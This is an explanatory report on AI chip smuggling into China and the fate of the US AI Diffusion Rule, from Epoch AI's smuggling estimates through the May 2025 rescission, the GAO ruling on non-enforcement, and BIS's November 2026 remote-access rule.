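The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up alleged diversions and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It separately estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of sellers and how much each sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about unobserved activity. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of diversion.

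Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's. But they don't independently confirm it, because ChinaTalk's estimate started from the Center's and Epoch AI used parts of the same model.

The estimate does not break smuggling down by tier. But the known allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, both involving Southeast Asian countries that were in Tier 2.

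The larger case involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI noted that the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half did.

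The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, in which case Epoch AI's total for known allegations would fall by more than a third.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that, in trade records for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference fits with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but mismatched records alone can't prove what was in the shipments. According to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), Malaysian customs also stopped 72 servers on their way to another Asian country.

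According to PC Gamer, Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of smuggling as "tall tales" in 2025 and told the *Financial Times* that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The newspaper had estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months, but it found no sign that Nvidia knew about or took part in the sales. The later Supermicro charges make Nvidia's denial much harder to accept.

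Security conditions alone might have stopped much of this if BIS had enforced them. Buyers as large as those in the two big cases would have needed a licence or approved status under the rule, and certification under Smith's version. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the company receiving the servers could not store or use the quantities it ordered, which an inspector should have been able to see. The twice-yearly inventories the rule required of approved companies could have revealed a shortfall like the one reported at Megaspeed.

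A cap would have been a useful backstop if the vetting failed. Each of the two cases involves more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice a country's ordinary three-year allowance. But some smaller cases on Epoch AI's list involve fewer than 1,700, so the small-order exception would have exempted them from the cap. For those, Anthropic's proposal to review more small orders would have mattered more than the cap.

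The AI Diffusion Rule would have been difficult to enforce in any case, because BIS would have had to vet buyers and inspect data centres across most of the world. By mid-2026, according to S&P Global, the agency was seeking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025. This difficulty is a reason to prefer a simple cap to a long list of conditions, though a cap wouldn't catch shipments that exporters hid from BIS.

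In November 2026 BIS introduced controls that require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion and excluded qualifying buyers based in the United States. The controls also cover data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, which could generally rent such chips abroad legally before then. Epoch AI excluded this rented computing power from its smuggling estimate, so Chinese companies may have obtained considerably more computing power through Tier 2 countries than it estimated.

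## The rescission of May 2025 and what followed

The administration's plan to drop the rule became public on 7 May 2025, when Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report about it. BIS promised a simpler replacement, and Smith testified to the Senate the next day. BIS officially announced the decision days later, just before companies had to comply on 15 May.

BIS dated the announcement 12 May in the PDF and 13 May on the web page. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, pointed out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the wording also differs slightly. The Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission in the PDF and "announced" one on the web page. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department had already rescinded the rule, but it had not legally done so, which caused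 trouble later.

### The official reasons

In the web version of its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the decision on the grounds that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

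The complaint about second-tier status is close to Smith's, and the one about innovation is closer to Nvidia's. These similarities don't show that either company caused the decision. Republican senators had also objected to the tiers in April. BIS named neither company, and it left out Smith's main commercial argument, that customers short of American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Smith's testimony can't have prompted the decision, since the plan was public the day before he spoke.

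The result was closer to what Nvidia wanted than to what Smith wanted, which was to remove only the caps. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce any of the rule, so the security conditions ended along with the caps. A cloud company in Poland no longer faced a country cap, but it also had no new duty to meet FedRAMP High or send BIS an inventory of its chips.

BIS said that it would later publish a regulation to formalise the rescission, and then a replacement. It set no date for either.

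### The guidance that came with it

BIS also published three guidance documents, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists. One, on Huawei's Ascend chips, relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, use or service an item if they know that somebody broke export controls to make or supply it. BIS suspected that the chips depended on American technology obtained in breach of those controls, so a company that used them could be breaking US law even outside the United States. BIS at first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated the controls, then softened this to a warning about "risks".

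This was the most relevant of the three documents to Smith's argument. He had wanted to keep customers from turning to Huawei by making American chips easier to get. BIS did that, but it also made Huawei's chips legally risky to buy.

Another document dealt with the training of Chinese AI models. It relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for a product that would not otherwise need one because of how the buyer plans to use it (Reed Smith, 2025). BIS warned suppliers that they could be liable if they knew about certain uses, so a supplier that knew little about its customers faced less risk of liability. BIS did not ban Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

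The last document advised companies on how to spot diversion. The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that companies would have to check their customers more carefully, even as the end of the rule opened up business with countries it would have limited. These checks partly overlapped with the security conditions, but they mostly involved looking for warning signs before a sale and did not include a yearly outside assessment of the buyer's data centres.

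The older chip controls remained. Companies still needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, or to several dozen other countries that BIS had added in 2023, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. They needed no licence to send chips to ordinary local buyers in most of Tier 2, including Poland and Malaysia.

### Microsoft's licences for the UAE

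BIS decided applications case by case for the countries where it still required licences. Smith described Microsoft's experience in a November 2025 post about its investments in the UAE. Under licences from the Biden administration, the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, an older model than the H100. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, using Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips.

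Smith wrote that Commerce had granted the September licences based on updated and stringent safeguards. Microsoft and its Emirati partner G42 had also agreed, in consultation with both governments, on terms for cybersecurity, the physical protection of data centres, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft was therefore working under roughly the arrangement Smith had recommended to the Senate, with strict security and no published cap. But the terms applied to one company in one country, and other applicants could not look them up in a regulation.

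The quantity was modest by the standards of the abandoned rule. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so if Microsoft compared the chips by that measure, the new licences covered:

60,400 × 5,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 19,000 H100-equivalents

That is less than two-fifths of the UAE's ordinary allowance under the rule. Other companies would have shared the allowance, and BIS could approve more licences later, so the comparison doesn't show that case-by-case approval was stricter overall. But ending the caps did not by itself bring a very large number of chips to the UAE.

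Case-by-case approval is also hard to reconcile with Smith's argument about confidence. A customer could at least work out from the AI Diffusion Rule how much computing power its country might receive by 2027, whereas a licence for this year's chips gives it little idea of what officials will allow next year.

In July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Smith complained about regulation without transparent rules. He was talking about access to AI models, but case-by-case chip licensing has the same weakness.

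### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS took nine months to produce a draft replacement. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, noted that the White House office that reviews regulations received the draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on 26 February 2026. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS had said that it meant to rescind "portions" of the Biden rule and write a more streamlined framework for the secure deployment of American AI technology abroad, a plan that sounds much like Smith's proposal.

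According to press reports, the draft set different requirements for different sizes of order and included demands for foreign investment in the United States. Size thresholds can be a sensible way to direct scrutiny, since a very large cluster is more useful to an adversary than a small one. The investment demands had a different purpose, since paying for American data centres does not make a country better at stopping smugglers. They might, however, have served the old rule's aim of keeping more AI infrastructure in America.

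The administration withdrew the draft in March. That left the Biden rule on the books, with BIS still refusing to enforce it.

### Was the rule still law?

Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked the GAO about this in November 2025. Her question concerned the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to pass a resolution rejecting the rule. If the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto, the rule is void and the agency can't issue another in substantially the same form, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

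The GAO replied on 12 May 2026, agreeing with Commerce that the planned rescission was not a final action because the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal a regulation. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after BIS announced the rescission.

But the GAO also found that the order not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule under the Act. The order applied to every company the regulation covered, had future effect and changed policy, and the department had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments.

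Commerce argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. It cited earlier GAO findings that similar decisions did not need to go to Congress, including one about a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. The GAO thought these cases were different because the underlying law had stayed the same for the people it covered. It also pointed to the Education Department's one-year suspension of penalties for student borrowers who missed payments. The borrowers still owed the money, interest still built up, and the penalties would return. Chip exporters, by contrast, could ignore the licensing and reporting requirements altogether, with no date set for the requirements to return.

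Commerce had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its case that the decision was an internal matter.

The finding mainly gave Congress a possible way to reject the order, which BIS had not submitted when Pillsbury wrote about the decision. It did not make BIS enforce the caps. Rejecting the order would have done little good for the rule's critics in either party, since it would have removed the legal basis for ignoring the caps without offering anything better.

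Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control law, so a later administration could in principle pursue shipments that broke the rule while it was in force. A company could reply that it had relied on BIS's public announcement. That seems like a good defence, but Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule.

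### The older controls caught up in the rule

The Biden administration had moved some existing controls into the AI Diffusion Rule, and it wasn't obvious whether the order not to enforce the rule covered them too.

One was the 2023 requirement for a licence to supply companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operated. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and that companies had asked BIS whether it still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS answered that it did. Greenberg Traurig said the requirement had remained "fully in force". Even so, BIS had taken more than a year to publish guidance on a basic protection against diversion.

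The doubt about chip foundries lasted longer. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design, and it may not know who will end up with them. In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of processor dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company called Sophgo.

BIS had tried to prevent a repeat with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published on 16 January 2025. The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. But the presumption has little effect unless controlled chips need a licence for their destination. The AI Diffusion Rule, published a day earlier, had required a licence for every country. Once BIS stopped enforcing that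 requirement, a foundry could argue that it didn't need to make the checks before sending dies to an unvetted designer outside China.

According to Moolenaar, many companies in the industry seem to have kept making the checks anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) also acted as though the foundry rule was still in force. In April 2026 it extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status to 31 December, which would make little sense if approval no longer mattered. Moolenaar was concerned that a company could still adopt the looser reading, or use the confusion as a defence if BIS later accused it of breaking the rules.

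He offered BIS two solutions. It could issue guidance that the worldwide licence requirement still applied to foundries, as it had done for Chinese subsidiaries in May. Or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced licences for Malaysia and four other countries. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS made the unusual statement that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

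The worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the separate control on model weights are gone. BIS kept some parts of the old rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its control over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster called the decision to keep these two provisions a "major development".

| Control | From May 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
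|---|---|---|
| Country cap and percentage limits | Not enforced | Rescinded |
| The rule's security conditions for approved companies | Not enforced | Rescinded |
| Licence for advanced chips to every country | Not enforced, with doubt about foundries | Rescinded; licences for five countries added to the older list |
| Licence for companies with a parent in China or another Tier 3 country | In force, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 | In force |
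| Large-scale rental of chips to those companies | Generally no licence needed | Licence needed above 12 million TPP |

The control on rentals is the largest addition. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traced the gap it fills to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a Tier 3 parent. That is a low threshold for AI training:

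12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites. An operator that was already providing this much has 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat.

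BIS gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a chip designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. Those places now include Singapore and Malaysia, so another front company there would be harder to use. But the change is narrower than the worldwide requirement Moolenaar had suggested, and a smuggler could try to set up in a country that isn't on the list.

BIS also threatened penalties, including import restrictions and new licence requirements, against governments that tolerate evasion. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had recommended a similar approach.

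BIS skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS relied on its powers under the 2018 export-control law. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the details.

As of December 2026, Poland and India have no cap, and ordinary buyers there need no licence. In the five newly listed countries, whether a buyer needs a licence depends largely on its nationality. A Malaysian cloud company needs one for advanced chips, while Microsoft can receive the same chips in Malaysia without one if the exporter files the required reports. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have favoured Microsoft over the Malaysian company, but with percentage limits and security conditions that no longer exist.
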